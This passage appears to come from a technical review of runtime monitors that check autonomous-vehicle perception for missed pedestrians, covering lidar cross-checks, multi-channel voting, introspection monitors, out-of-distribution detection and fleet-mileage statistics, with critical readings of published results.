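The researchers tested both checks by inserting errors into correct object lists from CARLA, a driving simulator. With half-metre cells, the lidar check reliably found objects that the list placed at least 0.7 metres too far away. On real lidar recordings it found about 90% of large position errors and missed the rest because some objects were partly or wholly hidden. The plausibility check caught sudden speed errors above 2 m/s but lasting ones only above 6 m/s. People walk at about 1.4 m/s, so a list that kept showing a walking woman as stationary, as Uber's software repeatedly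 did in Tempe, would pass the plausibility check. The experiment didn't include missed objects, which the team had studied in earlier work.

This design takes for granted that software can easily separate the road from what stands on it. If the filter keeps too many road points, the car brakes for the road, and if it removes too many, it may delete a child. The hierarchical monitor of 2022 addresses this problem in five steps:

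1. It arranges the lidar points as an image with one measurement per pixel. If two points compete for a pixel, it keeps the nearer one.
2. It works upwards from the bottom of the image. As long as the slope between neighbouring points stays below about 5 degrees, it treats them as road. A sharp rise marks an obstacle.
3. It gives each point an obstacle score between 0 and 1. Points on the road or above the car's clearance height get 0, points clearly between the two get 1, and the slope decides the rest.
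4. It keeps every point that scores above 0.9. For points between 0.5 and 0.9 it consults two neural networks, one using lidar and one using camera images, and keeps the point if they give enough support. It discards the others.
5. It turns the remaining points into an occupancy grid and compares that with the object list.

A checker that contains neural networks might inherit their weaknesses. The designers address this with the fourth step, "overlook prevention", which lets the networks add doubtful points to the evidence but not remove clear ones. The protection is weaker for someone lying flat on the road, because their points may score below 0.9, and whether those points count as evidence then depends on the networks.

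Buerkle and colleagues combined the monitor with PointPillars, a widely used lidar detector, and ran both on the Lyft recordings. They counted 3,046 objects on the road up to 36 metres ahead and 8.5 metres to the side, and treated any overlap with a label as a detection.

| Detector's confidence threshold | Misses, detector alone | Misses with monitor | False alarms, detector alone | False alarms with monitor |
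|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 4 | 224 | 179 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 115 | 124 |
| 0.3 | 34 | 4 | 45 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 4 | 9 | 62 |
| 0.8 | 542 | 4 | 0 | 58 |

Lowering the detector's threshold is simpler than adding a second channel, but here it did worse. At a threshold of 0.1, PointPillars still missed 18 objects and produced 224 false alarms. At 0.5 with the monitor, there were 4 misses and 62 false alarms. The detector was also erratic. At 0.3 it missed a cyclist in plain view, and raising the threshold by 0.1 made it miss a truck directly ahead.

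The four remaining misses were all vehicles heavily hidden behind another vehicle that the monitor did detect. The researchers reasonably consider these misses harmless, but there were four at every threshold, so the detector never contributed an object that the monitor lacked. Either PointPillars missed the same four vehicles, or the monitor deleted them as ghosts because its grid was empty there. If the two channels had failed independently, they would have been expected to miss only about 0.02 of the same objects at a threshold of 0.1, but both relied on the same lidar, whose beams could not pass through a parked car.

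The evaluation frames also came from the same scenes as the training frames, so the networks had been trained on very similar images. And the results do not separate pedestrians from vehicles, which are larger and easier to find.

### Locating the channel that failed

A conflict between two channels shows that at least one is wrong, but not which. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) try to identify the faulty channel with a diagnostic graph, which links each way a component can fail to the tests that might reveal it. Suppose the lidar and radar detectors each report one obstacle and the camera detector reports none. A single camera fault explains why the camera disagrees with both of the others while lidar and radar agree. The alternative, that lidar and radar have both reported the same nonexistent obstacle, requires two faults.

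Real tests are unreliable, so the researchers also offer a probabilistic version. The chance that a test passes is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \prod_i (1 - d_i)^{f_i}\,(1 - a_i)^{1 - f_i}$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if fault $i$ is present and 0 otherwise, $d_i$ is the chance that the test detects the fault, and $a_i$ is the chance of a false alarm. Take a detection probability of 0.9 and a false-alarm probability of 0.05 for each of two detectors. If only the camera misses a pedestrian, the test passes with probability 0.1 × 0.95, or about 10%. If camera and radar both miss her, the formula gives 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. But two detectors that overlook the same person report the same number of objects, so a test that compares those numbers will pass. The formula is most confident in the situation where the comparison is useless, a limitation of such tests that Antonante and colleagues acknowledge when they introduce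 them.

The method's mathematical guarantees also depend on the quality of the tests. In the system studied, the method can correctly identify up to five simultaneous faults if every test is perfect. The number falls to three if a test may pass when everything it covers has failed. There is no guarantee if a test may pass whenever any fault is present, and the tests that are easiest to build are of this kind.

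The researchers evaluated the method in the LGSVL simulator with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They ran 18 tests every 0.3 seconds in scenarios such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck. The probabilistic version correctly classified 93.30% of possible failures as present or absent. Accuracy was higher for outputs, such as the camera's list of obstacles (96.72%), than for the modules that produced them (83.03%). These figures include the many correct findings that nothing was wrong. Recall was 67.12%, so about a third of the failures went unidentified.

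A cruder rule, which treats every failed test as a fault, was better at detecting whether anything was wrong. It was right in 89% of the samples, against 77% for the probabilistic version, which sometimes classified a failed test as a false alarm. A car that only has to decide whether to slow down may therefore do better with the cruder rule. Locating the fault is more useful to the engineers who repair it and to accident investigators.

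In a separate demonstration, a deer crosses the road in front of the simulated car. The radar detects it and the camera doesn't, so the monitor raises an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. At 8.43 m/s, the car would need 1.4 seconds to stop. The deer then leaves the radar's field of view and enters the lidar's. The camera and lidar miss it, so every test passes and the alarm stops for a few metres until the radar detects the deer again. In ten runs in varied light and weather, the alarm came 7.54 seconds before the collision on average, with no false alarms.

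A car that braked at the first alarm would have stopped in time, but one that resumed its speed once the channels agreed might have hit the deer. The researchers suggest the test could treat an obstacle as still present after it leaves a sensor's view. That would help with the deer, but not with an animal or a person that no sensor had detected.

### The arithmetic of a vote

With three channels, the car can take a vote and accept an object if at least two report it. Suppose each channel misses 1% of pedestrians and the misses are independent. The vote fails if exactly two channels miss the pedestrian or all three do:

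$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 = 0.000298$$

That is about 0.03%, or one pedestrian missed in every 3,400 instead of one in every 100. Few other measures could reduce misses this much without improving any of the detectors.

The calculation stands or falls with independence. A common-cause failure occurs when one condition, such as darkness or fog, makes several supposedly independent channels fail together. If such a condition blinds all three channels in 0.2% of cases, and each misses 1% independently in the rest, the miss rate becomes

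$$0.002 + 0.998 \times 0.000298 \approx 0.0023,$$

or 0.23%, nearly eight times the earlier result. Making each channel ten times better would lower it only to 0.20%. No vote can go below that floor, because in those cases no channel has a pedestrian to vote for.

The voting rule also affects false alarms. The following table shows the effect if each channel independently reports a pedestrian in 1% of empty scenes.

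| Rule for accepting a pedestrian | Misses, independent channels | Misses with shared blindness in 0.2% of cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel only | 1% | 1.2% | 1% |
| Two of three channels | 0.03% | 0.23% | 0.03% |
| Any of three channels | 0.0001% | 0.20% | 3% |

A majority vote is a good compromise when misses and false alarms are equally bad, but near a pedestrian a miss is worse. In the simulated deer crossing, only the radar detected the animal, so a majority vote of the three sensors would have missed it. A car can avoid this by using the vote for ordinary driving and treating even one sensor's report of an object directly ahead as a reason to slow down.

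Fog and darkness are familiar causes of several channels failing together, and engineers counter them by mixing sensor types. Lidar emits its own light, so it works at night, and radar is less affected by fog. Mixing sensors does not remove every shared cause of failure. Antonante and colleagues point out that two classifiers trained on similar data can make the same mistake. A van can hide a child from every sensor on the car's roof, and an error in a shared map or in the car's calibration can corrupt every channel at once.

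Buerkle and colleagues at Intel raised another difficulty in 2021. They doubt that engineers can build several channels that are both diverse enough and equally good, and they note that the weakest channel often determines how the whole system behaves. They therefore prefer one strong detector with a small checker to three full detectors.

An engineer who wants to use the favourable figure of 0.03% therefore has to show that shared misses are rare. Disagreements between the channels can't show this, because the channels agree when both miss. By the formula for validation targets, 95% confidence that shared misses occur in fewer than 0.2% of encounters requires about 1,500 labelled encounters without one. That number is manageable, but the sample has to include fog, darkness and odd postures as often as they occur on the road.

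### The Connected Dependability Cage

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) combines a vote with a fallback for unfamiliar scenes. The design runs several different perception models side by side. The monitor calculates a safe zone around the car from its speed, steering angle, braking distance and size, and ignores objects outside it. Inside the zone, it compares the models' object lists by class, distance and size, within tolerances from a hazard analysis. A majority of the models must confirm each object, and a voter excludes any model that deviates too far.

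Voting doesn't help when all the models get a scene wrong, so an anomaly monitor checks the camera images for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data the networks were trained on. When it finds one, the car is supposed to switch to a detector that uses no machine learning. This fallback groups lidar points into clusters and fits simple shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. If the car can't resolve the problem, a remote operator takes over.

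The team, at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany, had first tried the comparison on a stationary 1:8 scale model car. In *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) placed a wooden dummy where only one of two detectors found it. The monitor reported an inconsistency when the dummy stood inside the zone but not when it stood outside. It also correctly accepted a traffic light that both detectors found.

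They did not test a dummy that both detectors missed, but their published algorithm returns "consistent" if both object lists are empty. The channels were also less independent than they look, because both used the same type of small neural network and took their distances from the same lidar camera.

For the 2026 study, the team moved to a real Volkswagen ID.3 in a parking lot. In one test, they put a box with a picture of a car on it in the road. The camera model classified it as a truck and the lidar model did not classify it, so the monitor triggered an emergency stop. In another, an actor lay in the car's path. The anomaly monitor flagged the unusual posture and the car stopped. After the researchers retrained the network on the recording, it recognised the person and the monitor no longer triggered, so the actor's safety again depended on the ordinary planner.

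These tests show that the monitors can work on a real car, but the researchers describe the tests as qualitative and report no miss or false-alarm rates. The car had only two perception models, so a majority vote could not identify a faulty one. The team had also not yet tested the switch to the rule-based fallback.

The car also adds to the fleet's record by saving its sensor data whenever either monitor raises a flag. Engineers can use these recordings to find weaknesses and retrain the networks. But if every model misses a pedestrian in an ordinary-looking scene, neither monitor raises a flag and the car doesn't save the data.

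### Branches, spray and a cardboard truck

A checker that looks only for solid objects will sometimes brake for things that a driver would ignore. On the Lyft recordings, the hierarchical monitor designed by Buerkle and colleagues raised false alarms over bushes at the edge of the road, low branches, and spray behind a car on a wet surface. The designers attribute some of the false alarms over bushes to inaccurate maps. They say that avoiding a low branch may be sensible anyway, since it could damage the sensors, and that engineers can otherwise lower the clearance height. Spray requires a vehicle in front, so they think the car would only keep a slightly longer distance.

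These replies are plausible for a car that responds mildly, such as by easing off the accelerator. They are weaker for one that makes an emergency stop at every conflict, as the Volkswagen did for the box. The monitor reacted because two models classified the box differently, although stopping for a box in the road is defensible. Detectors may well also disagree about whether someone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist, and a car that braked to a stop each time would endanger the traffic behind it.

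Both teams limit the check to a zone around the car's path, which removes many needless alarms but also some useful ones. The Lyft evaluation covered only the road, so it did not measure whether the monitor would notice a child on the pavement who was about to run into the road.

Buerkle and colleagues report a false-alarm rate below 2%, but this is the share of the monitor's reports that were wrong, and passengers care how many times an hour the car brakes unnecessarily. An operator who finds that hourly rate unacceptable may delay the braking, as Uber did in Tempe, or turn the check off.

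The designers answer the objection that the checker shares the detector's blind spots by proposing more varied sensors and detection methods. Buerkle and colleagues concede that their monitor and detector use the same lidar, and recommend other types of sensor for a finished car. The Clausthal design adds a detector that doesn't depend on training data. These measures help when a network fails to recognise something the sensors have registered, but not when no sensor on the car can register it, as with a child behind a van.

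### Evidence from other cars and the roadside

A car across the junction may have a clear view of that child. Castelino and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center propose that connected cars and roadside sensors broadcast the objects they detect, and that pedestrians' phones report their positions. A monitor would merge these reports into a common picture of the street and compare each car's object list with it. If four participants reported a pedestrian and one car did not, that car could switch to its fallback.

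Their paper presents a concept and a plan for a simulation, but no results. It leaves open where the monitor should run. A roadside or cloud computer would be independent of the car's own hardware, but it might receive the data too late and would have only what the car transmits. A monitor on board could have access to more data, but it would have to process a large volume of messages without slowing the software it checks. The researchers suggest dividing the work, with sensor health checks on the car and comparisons of perception outside it.

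*Beyond Line of Sight* (Antonopoulos, Bolovinou and colleagues, 2026) gives numbers for an occupancy grid shared between cars. Each cell starts with a 50% probability of being occupied, and every car that can see the cell updates it by Bayes' rule. Suppose each car reports an occupied cell correctly 90% of the time and wrongly reports an empty one as occupied 5% of the time. After one car reports an object, the probability rises to 95%. If a second car then reports the cell as empty, it falls to 65%. A middling value like this suggests that one of the cars may be wrong, and if several others contradict the same car, that car is more likely to be the one at fault.

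The researchers tested the method at a roundabout, using the CARLA simulator with a vehicle in the loop. With perfect knowledge of its position, a single car identified 82% of the occupied cells in its view. Six cars together identified 94% and covered more than three times the area. However, the share of cells reported as occupied that really were fell from 94% to 87%, so a larger share of the reports were false alarms.

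Errors in the cars' estimates of their own positions largely cancelled the gain. When these errors had a standard deviation of two metres, the six cars found 81% of the occupied cells, slightly fewer than the single car that knew exactly where it was. An error of that size can also make a pedestrian on the pavement appear to be in the lane. The experiment left out the radio network, and with it the lost messages and congestion of a busy junction.

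The update rule treats the cars as independent observers. They view the road from different places, so a van that hides a child from one car may not hide her from another. An extra sensor on the same roof can't provide that second viewpoint. But six cars from one manufacturer may all run the same neural network, and all six drive through the same fog, so they can make the same errors.

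## The view that the detector's own signals predict its misses

Some researchers think that a detector's activations, or the conditions in which its neural network is working, can warn of a missed pedestrian even when the detector's object list shows an empty road. Activations are the many intermediate values that the network computes while turning sensor data into that list. A second lidar, a roadside camera or a neighbouring car can also reveal a miss, but each costs money, and the neighbouring car may not be there, whereas the detector is always on board.

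The best argument for this view is that an object the detector misses may still affect its network's activations. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges or small groups of lidar points, later layers respond to larger arrangements, and only the last step produces boxes with scores. A woman half hidden behind a parked car may affect the early layers but get no box, so the activations may hold information about her that the object list does not. They may also reflect conditions that make any miss more likely, such as a crowd or sparse lidar points.

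Engineers can add such a monitor to a finished detector without changing the detector, and the monitor needs little computing power. It also responds to the weaknesses of the particular network it monitors. Ferreira and colleagues point out that two networks trained on the same data can behave differently on a new image, so it is hard to predict which of them will fail by examining only the image. But if a van hides a child from every sensor, neither this monitor nor any other onboard check can reveal the child.

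### Confidence and uncertainty

The simplest signal is the detector's confidence score, but it predicted misses worse than guessing when Yatbaz and colleagues tested it with the CenterPoint lidar detector. They treated a frame as suspect if its highest score was low. They measured performance by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a monitor gives a higher alarm score to a random frame with a miss than to a random frame without one. The confidence score's AUROC was 0.436, while guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. The likely reason is that misses happen mostly in busy scenes, where the detector is also more likely to give at least one object a very high score.

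Confidence scores are still useful if a monitor is trained to interpret them. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, trained a classifier on the scores of two camera detectors and reached AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.85. The scores evidently contain information about misses, but a simple rule such as treating low scores as a sign of danger doesn't extract it.

Other methods try to measure the network's uncertainty directly. In Monte Carlo dropout, the software runs the network several times on the same image, each time with a random selection of its units switched off. If the answers vary widely, the network is uncertain. Ferreira and colleagues say that a sound estimate of uncertainty would in theory be all that a monitor needs, but the accurate methods are too slow for a moving car, and the faster approximations are not reliable enough for safety. The runs can also all overlook the same pedestrian,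 as two detectors with the same blind spot can, and the monitor then gets no sign of the miss because the answers agree.

### An unusual image and a missed pedestrian

Out-of-distribution detection reasonably assumes that a network does well on inputs like its training data and badly on others, so the monitor raises an alarm when an input looks unfamiliar. One way to measure unfamiliarity is with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code. It is trained only on the first network's training images, so it rebuilds similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, and a large error marks the input as unusual.

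An unusual input and a wrong output are different events, however. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a model $f$ as the set of inputs for which its answer matches the correct answer $\Omega(x)$:

$$D_f = \{x \mid f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

A monitor for unusual inputs can raise a needless alarm when a man carries a surfboard through traffic, because he may look unlike anything in the training data even if the detector finds him easily. The more dangerous case is a woman in an ordinary coat on an ordinary street whom the detector misses. The monitor raises no alarm because nothing in the image is unfamiliar.

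Guérin and colleagues measured how often this second case occurs, using small image classifiers and 27 sets of unusual images. They simulated a perfect monitor that flagged every unusual image and no others. When the unusual images showed entirely new kinds of object, this monitor missed more than 7% of the classifiers' errors in most experiments, because the classifiers also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the researchers had blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated the images.

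The line between normal and unusual images is also hard to draw. As the researchers brightened a set of test images in steps, one classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55% and 38%, with no clear step at which the images stopped being normal. One of the networks also misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, so even familiar images can produce errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a later study of how to set alarm thresholds, therefore evaluates monitors only by whether they reject wrong answers.

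The classifiers in these experiments assign one label to a whole image, which is simpler than finding every pedestrian in a street. The gap seems to be at least as wide for detectors. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) adapted three out-of-distribution methods to predict in which everyday photographs a detector had missed a person. The methods reached AUROCs of 0.525 to 0.543, hardly better than chance.

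Another risk is that a check on the detector's output can itself cause misses, depending on what the car does with the result. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the complete safety case for SMIRK, an older demonstrator of emergency braking for pedestrians that exists only in a simulator. When SMIRK's camera network reports a pedestrian, an autoencoder tries to rebuild the part of the image around the box. If the error is too large, the software dismisses the object as an anomaly and does not brake. This is meant to prevent "ghost braking" for things that are not people, such as the cones and pyramids that the team put in the simulated road. The autoencoder examines only objects that the network has already reported, so it cannot reveal a pedestrian the network missed, and if it wrongly dismisses a real pedestrian, the car will not brake.

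On verification images of objects up to 80 metres away, the check cut false detections from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. All 2,762 additional misses were within 50 metres of the car, and 2,546 of them were men. On an earlier test set, the check had added only 20 misses. Each set used different simulated figures, so the autoencoder probably couldn't rebuild a male figure that was absent from its training images. The software also kept ignoring any object it had rejected. SMIRK still met its requirement, which allowed it to miss 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. In the main system test, it braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23.

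Borg and colleagues turned the check off for objects less than 10 metres away because it was too unreliable at that range. When they first gave the autoencoder the whole image, it could not pick out a small object, but it showed promise at recognising nightfall or heavy fog. Out-of-distribution detection may therefore be better at recognising that a car has left its operational design domain than at judging a single pedestrian.

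### From labelled frames to an alarm

Introspection, in this research, means predicting a network's errors from its own activations. An introspection monitor learns from frames in which the detector is known to have missed something, so it can in principle raise an alarm even on a street that looks familiar. TRIM, which Yatbaz and colleagues presented in October 2026, is one of the simplest of these monitors to follow.

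1. The researchers run the finished CenterPoint detector on 22,507 frames from nuScenes, a public collection of 20-second drives that people have labelled at two frames per second.
2. A program compares each object list with the labels under the three-metre rule, and marks a frame as an error if the detector missed any road user in the corridor ahead. This applies to 3,040 frames, or 13.5%.
3. For every frame, the program reads two early stages of the detector. Together they have 384 channels, each of which maps how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place around the car. The program reduces each channel to five numbers: the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. That makes 1,920 numbers per frame.
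4. A small network takes these numbers for four successive frames, which span 1.5 seconds. It learns to output the probability that the detector has missed something in the latest one.
5. In a car there would be no labels. The monitor would calculate the same numbers from the live activations and raise an alarm whenever the probability exceeded a threshold that the engineers had set.

The monitor is new in that it uses several frames. When a person gradually disappears behind a parked van, fewer lidar points hit her from one frame to the next. A monitor that sees only the latest frame cannot detect that decline. For comparison, a second monitor was trained in the same way on single frames, and both were tested on 6,019 frames from other drives. The AUROC rose from 0.686 with one frame to 0.704 with four. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the frames with errors, false alarms fell from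 81.8% to 75.9% of the error-free frames.

This improvement is small, though it also appeared with a different selection of layers. The four-frame monitor had scored 0.736 on the frames used for tuning, so the choice of drives seems to affect the result more than the additional frames do. False alarms are a bigger problem. At the 95% setting, the monitor would have raised about 870 correct alarms and 3,900 false ones, covering nearly four-fifths of the test frames. At a threshold that caught half of the error frames, it would still have gone off in 24% of the frames without errors.

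The monitor can also predict misses to some extent before they happen. In a version that used an additional layer, the AUROC was 0.697 for misses half a second ahead and 0.687 for misses a second and a half ahead, about the same as for the current frame. These figures may overstate how well it predicts new misses, because a pedestrian the detector is already missing will often still be missed a second later.

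An alarm from TRIM means that the detector may have missed a road user somewhere in a corridor 50 metres long. It doesn't identify the place, so the car could slow down but not steer around anyone. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend using TRIM as a computationally light addition to other evidence, not as a safety mechanism in its own right.

### Which layers carry the warning

A network has many layers, and researchers have had to find by trial which ones to monitor. Yatbaz and colleagues got the best results from the early and middle stages of their lidar detector, and adding a later stage made the monitor worse. Many earlier monitors for camera detectors had used only the last layer of the network's main part. In Layer Feature Attention (LFA), which Keser and Knoll published in June 2026, the monitor learns how much weight to give each of the four main layers. It averages each layer's output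 into a list of numbers, and a small network called an attention module weights and combines the lists.

Keser and Knoll label a frame as an error if the detector misses any vehicle or person in it. A detection counts if it has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5 with the annotated box. Earlier researchers often trained monitors to predict a frame's average precision, but missing one child can have little effect on that score when there are many correct detections. The stricter label avoids this problem, but it gives a missed distant truck the same weight as a missed child in front of the car.

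The tests of LFA used two public collections of driving images, KITTI and the larger, more varied BDD100K, and two detectors, DETR and Faster R-CNN. In the following table, the first number in each cell is the AUROC and the second is the share of error frames that the monitor missed at its chosen threshold.

| Images and detector | Confidence scores only | Last layer only | LFA |
|---|---|---|---|
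| KITTI, DETR | 0.854; 18.1% | 0.891; 6.0% | 0.912; 21.0% |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.735; 31.3% | 0.793; 19.9% | 0.842; 19.9% |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.798; 41.9% | 0.774; 33.3% | 0.805; 13.2% |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.701; 16.5% | 0.697; 4.2% | 0.716; 3.1% |

LFA has the highest AUROC in every row, including against a third baseline that filters the last layer before using it. But AUROC averages over all thresholds, whereas a car has to use one. In the first row, LFA missed 21% of the error frames, more than three times as many as the simpler last-layer monitor. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also produce more false alarms.

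The last row looks excellent, with only 3.1% of error frames overlooked. Keser and Knoll do not report false-alarm rates, but it is possible to work out a minimum. Whenever an error frame is above the threshold and an error-free frame below it, the monitor has ranked that pair correctly. The AUROC therefore cannot be smaller than the share of errors caught multiplied by the share of error-free frames left alone:

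$$0.716 \ge 0.969 \times (1 - F)$$

The false-alarm rate $F$ must then be at least 26%.

Keser and Knoll show two false alarms from KITTI in which the detector had found a bicycle or distant vehicles that were not labelled. They suggest that the monitor may be revealing gaps in the labelling. Even if it is, both alarms for a missed object were wrong, because the detector had found these objects.

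With Faster R-CNN, LFA gave half of its attention weight to the second layer on KITTI and two-thirds to the third layer on BDD100K. Keser and Knoll suspect that deeper layers are more useful on BDD100K because its weather and light vary more. If the most useful layers change with the data, a monitor trained in one city may rely on the wrong layers in another. Keser and Knoll trained and tested a separate monitor on each dataset, so their results don't show whether this happens.

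### Comparing the detector with a general-purpose network

TRIM and LFA use only the detector's activations. Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction, which Zimmermann and colleagues at two Fraunhofer institutes in Germany published in March 2026, adds a second network. This is DINO, which learned to represent images in general from a large collection of unlabelled pictures. The monitor converts the activations of the detector, YOLOv8, into a list $e_d$ of 64 numbers, and DINO's description of the same picture into another list $e_w$. It then calculates how closely the two point in the same direction:

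$$s = \frac{e_d \cdot e_w}{\lVert e_d \rVert\,\lVert e_w \rVert}$$

A value near 1 means that the lists agree. DINO may register a partly hidden figure or an odd posture that the detector's activations do not reflect, and the lists then diverge. The monitor learns to make $s$ high for pictures in which YOLOv8 found every person and low when it missed at least one. If $s$ falls below a threshold, the monitor rejects the picture as unsafe.

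Zimmermann and colleagues used everyday photographs from the COCO collection instead of driving scenes. YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in 2,693 test photographs. The researchers set the threshold so that the monitor would wrongly reject 5% of the safe photographs. The detector had found 84.5% of the people in the photographs the monitor accepted. Rejecting photographs at random would have left that figure at about 64.3%.

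The AUROC was 0.929, far above that of the out-of-distribution methods. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison is a little unfair, because those methods learned only from safe photographs. A classifier that learned from the same labels but used only DINO raised the share of people found to 69.1%, so most of the gain also required the detector's own activations. The comparison of directions matters less, since replacing it with an ordinary classifier lowered the result only to 83.7%.

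These are the best numbers among the three monitors, but they come from an easier situation than driving. The monitor only sets difficult photographs aside, without finding the people the detector missed, while a car still has to handle difficult scenes. Even in the accepted photographs, the detector had missed roughly one person in six. Running DINO alongside the detector also takes considerable computing time, which the researchers have yet to measure. They suggest running the check only every few frames, but that would delay the warning.

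### Rules that people can read

None of these monitors outputs a reason for its alarm that an engineer could check. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, predict misses from the detector's operating conditions instead of its activations. Their inputs are the weather, road type, time of day and measures of image quality such as brightness, contrast and blur.

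The method is a fuzzy one, which means that a scene can belong to a group to some degree. Each group has a typical example, or prototype $p$, and a scene with conditions $o$ belongs to it to the degree

$$\mu(o) = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert o - p \rVert^2 / \sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ describes how widely the group is spread. A scene identical to the prototype scores 1, and the score falls as the conditions differ more. During training, the software compares the conditions of each image with the detector's result. It adds the image to the nearest group or starts a new one, and learns for each group whether the detector is reliable there.

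The software formed ten groups from 6,127 images in BDD100K for a standard camera detector and classed two of them as unreliable. Both show city streets, one on clear nights in very dark, low-contrast images and the other on overcast days at particular values of brightness and contrast. Salvi and colleagues turned these results into a readable description of the operational design domain that excludes both groups. Safety engineers can question these exclusions, attach them to a claim in the assurance argument and test them again later, which they can't do directly with the 1,920 numbers that TRIM uses.

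The experiment concerned a stopped car ahead. To calculate a bound on the risk, the researchers assumed that the self-driving car meets a stopped vehicle every 500 metres, that the detector misses it with a probability of about 23%, and that every miss causes a crash. This gives one crash every 2.2 kilometres. Assuming that every miss causes a crash is deliberately pessimistic, because their own example requires 14 consecutive missed frames for a crash. But a bound so far above any acceptable risk can't support a claim that the car is safe.

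The fuzzy monitor did worse as an alarm than its designers suggest. Its "safety gain", the share of frames in which an alarm caught a hazardous miss, was zero, whereas a monitor that raised alarms at random caught some misses. But the random monitor needlessly interrupted the detector in 43% of frames, against 3% for the fuzzy one. Salvi and colleagues argue that little was left to gain because they had already excluded the unreliable conditions. Hazardous misses were indeed rare, at about one frame in 200, but their monitor caught none of them. These results don't fit the abstract's claim that the fuzzy monitor increased safety more than competing monitors.

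This kind of monitor is more useful for deciding where and when a fleet should operate than for protecting an individual pedestrian, because the detector may find one person and miss another on the same street in the same weather. The experiment also used the weather and road type from the data set's annotations, whereas a car would have to determine them itself and could get them wrong.

### A monitor that learns from known failures

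The main objection to this approach is that it relies on one learned component to check another. The monitor learns from labelled failures, but engineers need it most when the detector fails in a way nobody foresaw. If a strange scene causes the detector to make errors, it may also produce strange activations that the monitor has not learned to interpret.

Part of the problem is the source of the known failures. A detector makes fewer, and perhaps different, mistakes on the images it was trained on. Keser and Knoll therefore collected their examples from images outside the detector's training set. Zimmermann and colleagues took theirs from YOLOv8's training images, so their monitor may have learned from an unrepresentative set of misses.

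Zimmermann and colleagues reply that two random lists of 64 numbers almost always point in nearly perpendicular directions, which makes $s$ close to 0. If an unfamiliar picture disrupts either network's output, the two lists should therefore diverge and the monitor should reject the picture. On this argument, the monitor raises the alarm by default and needs no example of the new failure.

Without adjusting the threshold, they tested this on COCO-O, a collection of cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade figures, tattoos and photographs taken in bad weather. The following figures give, for each monitor, the share of people in the accepted pictures whom the detector had found.

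| Pictures | No monitor | Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction | Best out-of-distribution method using the detector's activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 64.3% | 84.5% | 65.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% | 68.3% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 29.5% | 34.1% |
| Tattoos | 9.5% | 11.9% | 11.2% |
| Average of all six unfamiliar types | 29.1% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

In the unfamiliar pictures that the monitor accepted, the detector had missed about two-thirds of the people, so unfamiliar pictures did not reliably trigger an alarm. Zimmermann and colleagues claim 85% for both ordinary and novel pictures in their conclusion, but their results support that figure only for the ordinary ones. The AUROC fell less sharply, from 0.929 to 0.803. The monitor could still rank pictures by risk, but a threshold set on familiar photographs no longer gave the same protection.

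The row for bad weather is the most relevant to self-driving cars, which rarely have to recognise people in sketches. Engineers would want the monitor to help most in fog and snow, but there it reduced the share of overlooked people only from 33.9% to 28.6%, a relative reduction of 16%, compared with 57% on ordinary photographs.

Guérin and colleagues avoid the need for known failures by fitting the monitor only to inputs the network handled correctly and treating everything else as suspect. In their experiments with image classifiers, leaving out the misclassified training images raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while about the same proportion of alarms were correct. But the out-of-distribution methods in the COCO test also learned only from safe photographs, and on ordinary photographs they were barely better than having no monitor. They came close to the failure-trained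 monitor only on unfamiliar pictures, and did better than it on sketches. To catch misses on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, an engineer may therefore need both kinds of monitor, and would have to accept the false alarms of both.

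## The view that the fleet's record can show fitness

Every monitor described so far depends on someone correctly anticipating, for instance, that lidar would still work where a camera failed, or that future misses would resemble the labelled ones. Judging a fleet by its record takes much less foresight. Waymo's robotaxis drove about 50 million miles without a human driver between the end of March and the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). Over such distances, cars meet people in carnival costumes, overturned trucks and black umbrellas at night, each about as often as it occurs on those streets. A test planner would have to think of each of these and guess how common it was.

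The record also measures whether anyone gets hurt, which is what matters most to the public. A count of injuries reflects tracking, planning and braking as well as detection. Nobody has to label images to get it, and a similar count exists for human drivers.

Even so, Waymo describes its crash statistics as "retrospective validation" and says that it judges the readiness of its cars through its safety case.

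### Three divided by the miles

Suppose a fleet drives $n$ miles without a certain kind of failure, such as a fatal crash. If the chance of a failure in any one mile is $p$, and the miles are independent of each other, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record one time in twenty satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

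$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

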